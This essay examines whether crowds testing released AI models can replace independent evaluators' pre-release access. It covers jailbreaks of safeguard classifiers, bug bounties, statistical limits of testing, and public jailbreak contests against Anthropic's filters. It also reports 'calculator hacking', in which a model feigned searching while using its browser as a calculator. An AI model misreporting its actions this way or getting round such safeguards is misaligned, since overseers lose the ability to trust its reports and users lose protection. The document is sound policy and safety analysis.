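# Whether outside testing after release can replace independent access to AI models before release

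## The two stages of testing and the claim that one can replace the other

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop customers from misusing those abilities. Because a company has reasons to judge its own product favorably, outsiders test the models too. A few of them start before release, by agreement with the developer, and the rest start at release with the version the public gets.

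Pre-release independent access lets evaluators who do not work for a model's developer test the model before it is offered to the public. In post-release outside testing, researchers, journalists, hobbyists and ordinary users test the model through a public account or a downloaded copy, and the developer does not choose them. Early access requires the developer to trust outsiders with an unreleased product, find staff to help them and perhaps delay the launch. Post-release testing requires none of this and can involve far more people. If it finds the same flaws, or more, a developer or government might reasonably question whether early access is necessary.

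### One model's life

In the first half of 2026, two closely related models from the American developer Anthropic together went through all the usual stages. The earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview, existed in many versions before anyone outside the company saw it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes snapshots saved at various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that developers add to prevent harmful use. A helpful-only version answers any request, so evaluators use it to measure what the model can do, including what it would normally refuse to do.

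Internal use, or use inside the company that built the model, came next. Early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities, and Anthropic worried that the model could damage the company's own computer systems. It therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Staff got an early version on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Outside groups, including government organisations, also received the model and tested it for risks such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with weapons. Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment. Such groups are selected evaluators, meaning companies, institutes or government bodies that get access by agreement with the developer, whether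 or not it pays them.

In early April, six weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave the model to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. This is a staged release, in which a developer gives access to larger and larger groups and decides at each step whether to continue.

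Anthropic then released a model in the same class on June 9, under two names. It gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with some safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers it instead.

Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and restored public access on July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Fable 5 that people could test in July therefore had different safeguards from the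 June version.

Updates of this sort mean that testing has no natural end date. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes new tests whenever a released model changes in a way that could raise the risk, such as when the developer connects it to web search. It also proposes new tests when outsiders discover new ways around safeguards, since that changes what people can get out of a model even if the model itself hasn't changed.

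OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divides a model's life in much the same way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Outside parties test the most capable models as part of the work on public release.

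### Jailbreaks, bounties and who holds the weights

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something probably harmless that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to June 30, including Amazon's, as minor. The US government evidently took a more serious view at first, and Anthropic complains that the industry has no agreed scale of severity, so the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of the total danger.

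Developers often pay people who report flaws, through programmes called bug bounties. Some bounties are open to anyone, and others are by invitation only. Anthropic ran one on Fable 5 and reported at launch that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. It added that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief initial testing period.

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in June because it is a hosted model, which runs only on servers controlled by its developer or by cloud companies working with the developer. Users send requests to it over the internet. With an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, anyone can download, copy and modify the weights, the numbers that define the model. Once people have copies, the developer can publish a better version but cannot change the old one on their machines.

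The stage of testing also determines how deeply a tester can examine a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on material the evaluator chooses). A developer can make even black-box access much more revealing by providing a helpful-only version of the model or switching off the classifiers.

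Selected evaluators sometimes get more access than ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how organisations working on biological and cyber risks tested the company's models with and without safeguards before release, and how several others could read the models' reasoning directly. An outside tester with a Fable 5 subscription can only prompt the model with its classifiers in place. Charnock and colleagues write that safeguards hide how capable a model is from evaluators who have only the commercial product, and that request limits may keep those evaluators from gathering enough data for a statistically sound result.

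For open-weight models the position is nearly reversed. Once OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, anyone could fine-tune them, which most selected evaluators cannot do with a hosted model at any stage. But testers also need the means to use the weights. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. It asked outside assessors to review its method rather than repeat the work, on the grounds that few organisations apart from the big AI companies have the necessary infrastructure.

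### When a model is tested and who tests it

People who compare early access with outside testing are usually comparing both when the test happens, before or after release, and how the tester is related to the developer. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe the tester's relation to the developer as a spectrum. It runs from first-party evaluation by the developer's own staff, through second-party evaluation under contract, to third-party evaluation by people with no contract. The spectrum doesn't specify when testing happens, so each kind of evaluation can take place before or after release.

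| | Selected evaluators | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Independent laboratories test early versions of GPT-5 by agreement with OpenAI | A public contest, open to anyone who signs up, to jailbreak a model ahead of its launch. The bug bounty that Anthropic ran on Fable 5 comes near to this, though the company did not state who could enter |
| **After release** | Researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, test Fable 5's old and new safeguards, as Anthropic reports | Security researchers send in possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme that Anthropic set up on the bounty platform HackerOne |

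The usual debate compares two opposite corners of this table, selected evaluators before release and outside testers after it. Because these differ in both who tests and when, the evidence is easy to misread. Suppose a crowd of outsiders finds flaws in a released model that three contracted laboratories had missed. The crowd may have done better because it was large and varied, in which case the developer could learn the same things sooner by opening a contest before launch. Or it may have done better because the model was by then in real use and connected to real tools, in which case the same three laboratories might also have found the flaws if they had tested again a month later. Neither explanation by itself is a reason to drop testing before release.

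Some testers are hard to place in the table. The Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards worked for a Glasswing partner with a standing agreement with Anthropic, so their report is a poor example of what unconnected outsiders can do. Other evaluators work on the developer's own premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four such research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are independent in the sense that OpenAI does not employ them, but they are much more closely connected to the developer than an anonymous hobbyist is.

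### What it would mean to be a substitute

Testing before release can find flaws and inform the decision whether to release a model and to whom. It can also help developers improve their safeguards. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a developer that strengthens its defences after evaluators show it specific attacks. Testing can also provide evidence to people who have no reason to take the developer's word, which the institute considers a benefit to both governments and the public. However, the institute thought the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify any system as safe.

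Post-release outside testing is a *substitute* for pre-release independent access in a given job if, without the early access, outside testing gets that job done at least as well as before. It seems fair to let outside testing grow in the meantime, for example through larger bounties or a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Replacement is full if this condition holds for all four jobs and partial if it holds for at least one. Showing that it holds for one job does not show that it holds for the others.

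Suppose, as a simplified case, that outside testers give the developer a complete list of a model's flaws exactly one week after every launch. No selected evaluator could find more. But the developer decided to release the model, and built its launch-day safeguards, without that list. The public gets the evidence seven days late, which may be tolerable. The developer can start repairing a hosted model on the eighth day, but if the model is open-weight, everyone who downloaded it in the first week keeps a copy with all the flaws.

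A mediocre selected evaluator who finds one flaw in ten a month before launch will find far fewer flaws than skilled testers do after release. Yet if that one flaw is serious, only the mediocre evaluator gives the developer a chance to hold the model back. Adding more testers or better ones after release can't change what the developer knew when it decided to launch. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that when evaluators have no access to real models before deployment, harm can follow because companies make worse decisions about deployment.

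The perfect list can help only with the next release decision, because a developer that knows everything wrong with this year's model can better judge next year's. How much it helps depends on how similar the two models are, and OpenAI's argument for learning through release relies heavily on that similarity.

### The argument for replacement

If outside testing can never inform the decision to release the model under test, one might think the case for full replacement is lost before it starts. In the strict sense just given, it is. But a defender has another way round, which is to argue that the decision does not need much informing, because a mistaken release does little harm and the developer can undo it. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has five premises:

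1. Outside testers find more flaws than selected evaluators do.
2. The flaws they find include the gravest ones.
3. Outside testers find the flaws, and the developer fixes them, before anyone does much harm with them.
4. The developer can repair or withdraw what it has released.
5. The version that the developer released is the version that carries the risk.

If all five are true, a developer loses little by skipping early access and saves the time and trouble involved. The argument depends on each of them. A thousand reports of rude or silly answers would not make up for missing one route to a biological weapon, so counting the flaws found is no substitute for judging how serious they are. The exposure period, the time from a model's release until testers have found a given flaw and the developer has fixed it, may be short for most flaws and still long enough for one determined attacker.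 If nobody can recall a model, it may stay dangerous however quickly someone finds the problem. And if the main danger lies in a version that the public never uses, even perfect public testing would examine the wrong version.

Different people hold different parts of this claim. Longpre and Appel come closest to saying that outside testers have greater reach. They write that thousands of independent researchers could help find and fix flaws faster, and their call is based on a longer paper with 34 authors. But they do not say that developers could do without contracted evaluators, and they ask providers to work closely with both groups.

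Anthropic makes a cautious version of the claim about timely repair in its case for launching Fable 5. It concedes that it probably cannot prevent all universal jailbreaks, but it aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Much of this depends on Anthropic's own monitoring. The company also hopes that it and its safety partners will be the first to find any major jailbreak, a hope that rests on selected evaluators at least as much as on outsiders.

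Both companies rely on being able to repair or withdraw hosted models. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user at once, although it did so under a government order and for reasons that went beyond the flaw itself. OpenAI says developers need to be able to pause or roll back a model. Neither company extends the claim to open weights, and OpenAI says explicitly that a decision to share weights should account for the ways a malicious party could modify the model.

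The premise about the released version has the least support. Anthropic held its 24-hour review weeks before any release because it feared what Mythos Preview might do inside the company, and METR has argued more generally that models can be dangerous before anyone releases them. OpenAI now places the start of the danger even earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI holds that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.

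None of these organisations and researchers defends full replacement. After an executive order of June 2, 2026, Anthropic promised US government partners expanded access to important new models before broad release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can carry out pre-deployment evaluations. The five-premise argument is a reconstruction, assembled from claims that different people make separately and for other purposes. Someone may well hold the whole argument, but it is worth testing either way, because a company or government that lets early access decline while citing the strength of outside testing is acting as though the argument were sound, whether or not anyone there would endorse it.

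### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable systems and learns from how each is used. It calls this iterative deployment, and it is the closest thing to a developed theory of learning after release. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI first published in March 2025, is the main statement of the approach.

OpenAI has changed its mind about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means an AI system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. OpenAI used to expect a single jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. If that were right, developers could do little except rehearse for the jump, and it would make sense to treat weak systems with more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI says this is why it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees the first AGI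 as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, each system resembles the one before, so the best way to prepare for the next is to study how people use and misuse the current one. Releasing systems in small steps also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

This is a serious argument, and it explains how testing after one model's release can inform the decision to release the next. A developer can learn a good deal from a year of experience with the old model if the new one is only slightly more capable, but much less if the new one is far ahead. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview a bigger jump in capability than most of its earlier releases, and its own testing before release revealed the abilities that led it to withhold the model. OpenAI partly acknowledges this limit, calling lessons from earlier models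 useful but not definitive for future ones. When the risk looks too high, it suggests testing in secure settings or limiting a model to trusted users.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that supports the claim. OpenAI had built a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never quite match real use.

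The lesson seems right, and it counts against relying on pre-release tests alone. It gives much less support to the argument that outside testing after release can replace independent access before it. OpenAI's own people noticed the trouble, and the model was not yet on public release, so the episode shows the value of monitoring real use but is not evidence about outside testers. OpenAI also says it could find the problems and pause in time because the use was limited and monitored. In the same text, it says that pre-deployment evaluations "remain essential".

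Iterative deployment goes further than the view that outside testing complements early access, which is roughly where Longpre and Appel and the AI Security Institute stand. Someone who holds only the complementary view wants more testing, by more people, at both stages, but needn't have an opinion on how soon a model should be released. OpenAI holds that some knowledge comes only from use, so delaying a release reduces safety as well as costing money. If a selected evaluator reports a worrying but ambiguous result a week before launch, someone with the complementary view would naturally give the evaluator more time, while a believer in iterative deployment has a reason to start a small release to trusted users and watch what happens. Under full replacement, there would be no such result, because nobody independent would have tested the model before release.

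Critics worry that a policy of learning by release will turn into releasing by default. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, objected in March 2025 that the company's text subtly favours release unless there is overwhelming proof of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If only overwhelming proof can stop a launch, a few days of testing by selected evaluators will rarely stop one, and early access becomes a formality even where it still exists.

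However, any default to release at OpenAI has exceptions. Under its formal policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet safety standards. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as sufficient, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

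## Why many outside testers may find more than a few selected evaluators

Anyone who argues that outside testing after release can fully replace independent access before release has to show that outside testers find more flaws than selected evaluators do, including the most serious ones. There are good theoretical reasons to expect outside testers to find more flaws, but the reasons to expect them to find the most serious ones are weaker.

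Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI*, their design for a shared system of reporting AI flaws, that far more potential evaluators work outside an AI company than inside it, and that these outsiders know about subjects the company's staff do not. In their view, outside evaluators also have no conflict of interest and can respond quickly when a new problem appears. Longpre and colleagues add that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially once customers use a system in ways nobody planned for.

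Contracted laboratories share some of these advantages, but their testers are less varied than the public. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that a security researcher would miss, and a tax adviser may notice a bad deduction. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, raises the possibility that models are easier to jailbreak in some languages than in others. If so, a team that works mostly in English could miss a weakness that a Bengali speaker would soon find.

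Independence affects what testers look for as well as what they report. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses the criticism that in-house testers favour their company's categories of harm over those that users might choose. A selected evaluator may do the same if the developer sets the scope of the contract.

However, the outsiders who test models are a narrower group than the public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places and that people from the Global South are consistently under-represented among evaluators. A user in Lagos who encounters a flaw adds to what outside testing finds only if she recognises it and tells somebody.

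### Many eyes and software bugs

The programmer Eric Raymond made a similar case for ordinary software in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay on the lessons he drew from Linux, an operating system built by volunteers. He argued that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will quickly become clear and the fix will be obvious to someone. He shortened this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Only the part about finding problems applies to hosted AI models, because Raymond's co-developers could read and repair the source code, while a person with a chatbot subscription can do neither.

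Raymond was generalising from experience. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, gave a mathematical account of how testing improves software, and it contains a reason to want varied testers. In their model a large program starts with many bugs, and each bug affects some fixed share of the possible tests. If bug *i* affects a share *E*ᵢ, it survives *t* random tests with probability e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). Testers soon hit the bugs that affect many inputs, and programmers remove them. The bugs that remain are mostly hard to trigger, so progress slows. Adding up all the bugs, Brady and colleagues show that the chance of the next test failing falls only as

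*k*/*t*,

where *k* is a constant that depends on the program's initial quality and on how much of it the testers cover. After 1,000 tests the failure rate is *k*/1,000, and cutting it to a tenth of that takes another 9,000. Earlier records of bugs in IBM's operating systems had shown the same slow improvement.

Brady and colleagues also prove what they call a version of Murphy's law, that debugging removes the fewest bugs consistent with the tests. Bugs outside the area the testers tried all remain. A team that keeps testing in its own way therefore sees fewer and fewer failures but learns very little about how the program will behave for a customer who uses it differently. In their experience, a new tester often finds a number of important bugs quite quickly in a program that has already been tested. They recommend having different testers work in parallel, which a developer can also arrange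 before release, but they still consider long field testing very important.

The same model provides the best theoretical support for the premise about grave flaws. Its equations hold for bugs of any one type, including those that could kill people, as long as there are a fair number of them. If grave flaws are numerous and scattered among the rest, people who find more flaws will tend to find more grave ones. But an AI model might have only one or two workable routes to a biological weapon. That is too few for the equations to hold, and there is no particular reason to think those routes lie where most outside testers are looking.

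Another difference is that correcting a software bug usually removes it, while repairing a language model may only make a request less likely to succeed. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. This makes the slow improvement in Brady and colleagues' model look, if anything, optimistic for AI.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues tested these ideas on 35 public bug bounties hosted by HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). The number of bugs found in a programme grew roughly as the number of participating researchers to the power of 1.10, so doubling the number of researchers was associated with about 2.14 times as many bugs.

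Each researcher, though, found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. The chance of finding another fell faster than the total reward rose, so researchers had reason to move to a new programme, and many did. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Discoveries also declined after a programme's launch, at a rate that would leave about 40% as many in the tenth week as in the first. Maillart and colleagues conclude that organisers should prioritise recruiting newcomers, even over keeping their most successful researchers. Newcomers bring different skills and habits, which researchers already in the programme cannot easily acquire.

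These results quite strongly favour having many testers, with some reservations. Programmes with more bugs to find may attract more researchers, which would explain part of the correlation. The study counted all bugs that earned a reward, regardless of severity. The participants hunted for security bugs, often for money, so they were probably much more skilled than the average chatbot user. If AI testers behave like these researchers, they will test a new model heavily at launch and much less once a rival releases another, even if millions of people are still using the first.

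### The arithmetic of rare flaws

Variety aside, sheer volume helps with flaws that appear only occasionally. Suppose a flaw appears with probability *p* each time someone uses a model, independently of other uses. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For small *p*, this probability is very close to 1 − e^(−*pn*), so it depends almost entirely on *pn*, the expected number of times the flaw appears.

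If a flaw appears once in 100,000 uses, an evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it. After release, if people use the model 10 million times a day, the flaw appears about 100 times a day, and somebody will almost certainly run into it within two hours.

The formula also shows how little a clean test result proves. Suppose *n* tests turn up no failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this, look for the *p* at which such luck would have only a 5% chance:

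(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *pn* ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate at that bound would still mean 3,000 failures a day.

However, the 10 million uses do not all count as outside testing, because most users are not testing anything and each sees only their own conversations. For a hosted model, only the developer can look across all the conversations, so part of the argument from numbers is an argument for the developer to monitor its product after release.

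Even the developer can overlook a flaw that has already appeared. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI searched about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, a sample of that size could reveal any kind that occurs in more than about 0.0004% of conversations. The researchers set their detection limit nearly seven times higher, at about 0.003%, because they assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They found no new kinds, but at 10 million uses a day, misbehaviour just below their limit would appear nearly 300 times a day.

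The formula also assumes that *p* is the same in tests as in real use. The OpenAI study mainly examined how closely tests can imitate use. The researchers took people's conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Where the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it had gone up or down 84% of the time. But it badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. More tests in the same environment would have made the estimate more precise without correcting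 that error, so testing a product as customers use it has a real advantage.

### What skill and access are worth

The chance of at least one success depends only on the product *pn*, so testers can raise it by increasing *p*, the chance of success per attempt, instead of *n*, the number of attempts. Suppose experts make 3,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is three, and the chance of at least one is 95%. If members of the public succeed once in 100,000 attempts, a hundredth of the experts' rate, they need 300,000 attempts, a hundred times as many, to reach the same 95%.

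Nobody seems to have measured how many extra testers it generally takes to make up for less skill, and the number must vary a great deal from flaw to flaw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a review of outside assessment at leading AI companies, notes that the effectiveness of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) depends on the skill of the people doing it. If nobody in the crowd is skilled enough to find a flaw, *p* is zero and more attempts won't help.

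Concentrating on one area has a similar effect. In Brady and colleagues' model, if a team spends all its tests on one hundredth of a uniform program, that part becomes as reliable as if the team had spread a hundred times as many tests over the whole program. A laboratory that works only on biological misuse can therefore learn much more about it from 10,000 tests than a crowd can from 10,000 tests spread over every area, though the laboratory will learn nothing about the other areas.

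Access can replace large numbers of testers more directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much repeated sampling alone can reveal. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely reply to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

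The researchers then showed how to avoid most of that work. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more willing to give harmful answers, and collected its replies. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each reply by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. For example, a harmful reply that the alteration made a hundred times more likely counted one hundredth as much.

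Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, an ordinary tester would need about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one example.

An evaluator needs either a model's weights or a developer willing to run this technique, so outside testers can also use it on open-weight models.

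### Why a crowd is smaller than it looks

The formula treats attempts as independent, but members of a crowd copy one another. In 2023 people shared jailbreaks on the website Jailbreak Chat and voted for those they liked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used the votes to trace when prompts went viral. Its simulation of how people choose jailbreaks assumed that novices want one that works quickly and so rely on the votes.

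Suppose that the 300,000 crowd attempts in the example consist of 3,000 different prompts, each used 100 times, and that copies of a prompt always get the same result. The crowd has then made only 3,000 distinct attempts, and its chance of finding the flaw drops from 95% to about 3%. In reality, repeating a prompt can help, since Angell and colleagues got new results just by asking again. The true chance is therefore somewhere between these figures, depending on whether finding the flaw takes a new idea or only repeated attempts. Bug bounties also suffer from duplicated work. Paying only the first person to report a bug encourages everyone to hurry, but ten people can still spend a week on the same bug.

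Outside testers also tend to look for the problems that bring them rewards. A screenshot of a famous chatbot swearing or praising a dictator will entertain thousands of people, while evidence that it gives slightly worse advice to patients with kidney disease will attract much less attention. Longpre and colleagues mention that many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Companies can use money to redirect some of this effort, as Anthropic has tried to do with its jailbreak contests, but many bounties cover only traditional security bugs, not problems such as bias or misinformation. In the bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied, researchers gradually moved to newer programmes even though bugs found later earned higher rewards on average.

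Many of the most serious flaws are also hard to recognise. A hobbyist may get a model to write convincing instructions for growing a dangerous virus, but testing them requires a suitable laboratory and permission to use it. If a model reveals secret details of nuclear weapon design, the hobbyist can't tell them from plausible nonsense, whereas a government evaluator with the right clearance can check. Other tests are slow. To learn whether a model can take over a company's network unaided, an evaluator may spend weeks building a realistic network. Few people will do that unpaid and with no promise that their account will stay open.

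The groups overlap somewhat. Some virologists have chatbot subscriptions, and a university department or a security company may have both the equipment and the time. But such testers are few, so a defense of outside testing that relies on them depends mostly on the right specialists testing models uninvited, rather than on the number of testers. That may happen in computer security, which has a large profession and a long tradition of bounties. It seems less likely for biological and nuclear weapons.

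### Forecasting rare failures before release

The argument that many testers may find more than a few also depends on the assumption that evaluators can learn only about failures they have seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) challenges this assumption with a method for using a small sample to estimate how a model will behave at a much larger scale. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

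An ordinary test records whether a model's reply to a query was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measure the *probability* of a harmful reply to each query, which can be very small without being zero. Suppose all 1,000 queries in a test get safe replies. Some of them still had a much higher probability of a harmful reply than others, and the pattern among the highest probabilities gives some indication of how high the worst would be among 100,000 queries.

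The researchers found a fairly regular pattern. If *P* is the probability that a query draws a harmful reply, then −log *P* for the riskiest queries shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a *P* of 1 in 10⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *P* of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a *P* of 1 in 100, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a *P* of 1 in 10. An evaluator who had seen nothing worse than 1 in 10,000 could predict that someone will eventually find a query that draws a harmful reply one time in ten. To make such predictions, the researchers plot the ten highest-scoring queries on a scale where this pattern forms a straight line, then fit a line and extend it.

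Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. In wider tests of forecasts for the single riskiest query, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be good enough for a release decision when the alternative is to report that nothing went wrong in 900 tests.

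Most of these experiments relied on the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which evaluators of a hosted model often cannot see. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, developed a method that needs only prompts and replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event by multiplying the probabilities of a series of more common steps towards it. For example, if one prompt in ten gets a long reply, one in ten of those gets a very long reply, and one in ten of those gets an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long reply is 1 in 1,000. At each step, the method generates new prompts close to the worst ones so far. It could estimate how often models behave wastefully, such as by writing far too much, with as few as 200 tests. But the results varied substantially with the kind of starting prompt, and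 the researchers warn against treating them as estimates of what happens in real use.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts have a similar limit. The researchers assume that people will send the same sort of queries after release as the evaluators sent before it, and that attackers don't adapt to what they see, but real attackers do adapt and share what works. The researchers also checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They expect the pattern to continue and may be right, but *Escaping Alignment* gives some reason for caution. In its experiments on mid-sized open-weight models, the success rate of repeated jailbreak attempts did not follow the fixed power law that earlier work had reported. This doesn't refute Jones and colleagues, who forecast a different quantity, but it does show that a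 regular trend in this field can change when measured over a longer range.

A developer may also learn from a forecast that one query in 100,000 will probably defeat the safeguards, but not which one, and a weakness is hard to repair without an example of it. Outside testers routinely produce working examples. Researchers are looking for ways to produce realistic examples of rare behaviour on demand, but *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested some of these methods on simple text patterns and found none of them both efficient and faithful to what the model would really do.

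The argument from numbers is therefore weaker for some flaws than for others. If evaluators can name a danger in advance and write typical queries for it, a few thousand well-chosen tests can now do much of what once seemed to need millions of users, and do it in time to affect the release. Help with chemical weapons and most of the other dangers that governments worry about are of this kind. Forecasting helps much less with a failure that nobody has thought of, since there is nothing to measure and extrapolate. Evaluators can sometimes catch such a failure by reading realistic simulated conversations, as OpenAI says it could have done with calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but only if the failure is fairly common. A large and varied public still has a clear advantage in finding rare and unexpected failures, at least when an ordinary user can recognise them on sight.

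## What direct comparisons of crowds and selected testers show

In theory, a large public is better at finding rare flaws that anyone would recognise, and specialists are better at finding dangers they can name in advance. The cleanest test of this would give a crowd and a few selected evaluators the same model, the same goal and the same amount of time. No recent case quite does that, but in a few, both kinds of tester attacked similar systems and the results were published. Nearly all of these testers were looking for jailbreaks, where success is fairly easy to define, so the results are a poor guide to flaws such as bias or bad medical advice.

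### Two crowds against Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks, one for the user's messages and one for the model's replies. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, had its model Claude generate many example conversations from the list, and used them to train the filters to tell the two kinds apart. Against 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

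Anthropic also had people attack the filters twice. It first offered independent jailbreakers up to $15,000 to find a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

The other test was a public demo that ran for a week in February 2025. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight of the demo's chemical weapons questions. Four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline because it needed changes from question to question and fed the model parts of one answer.

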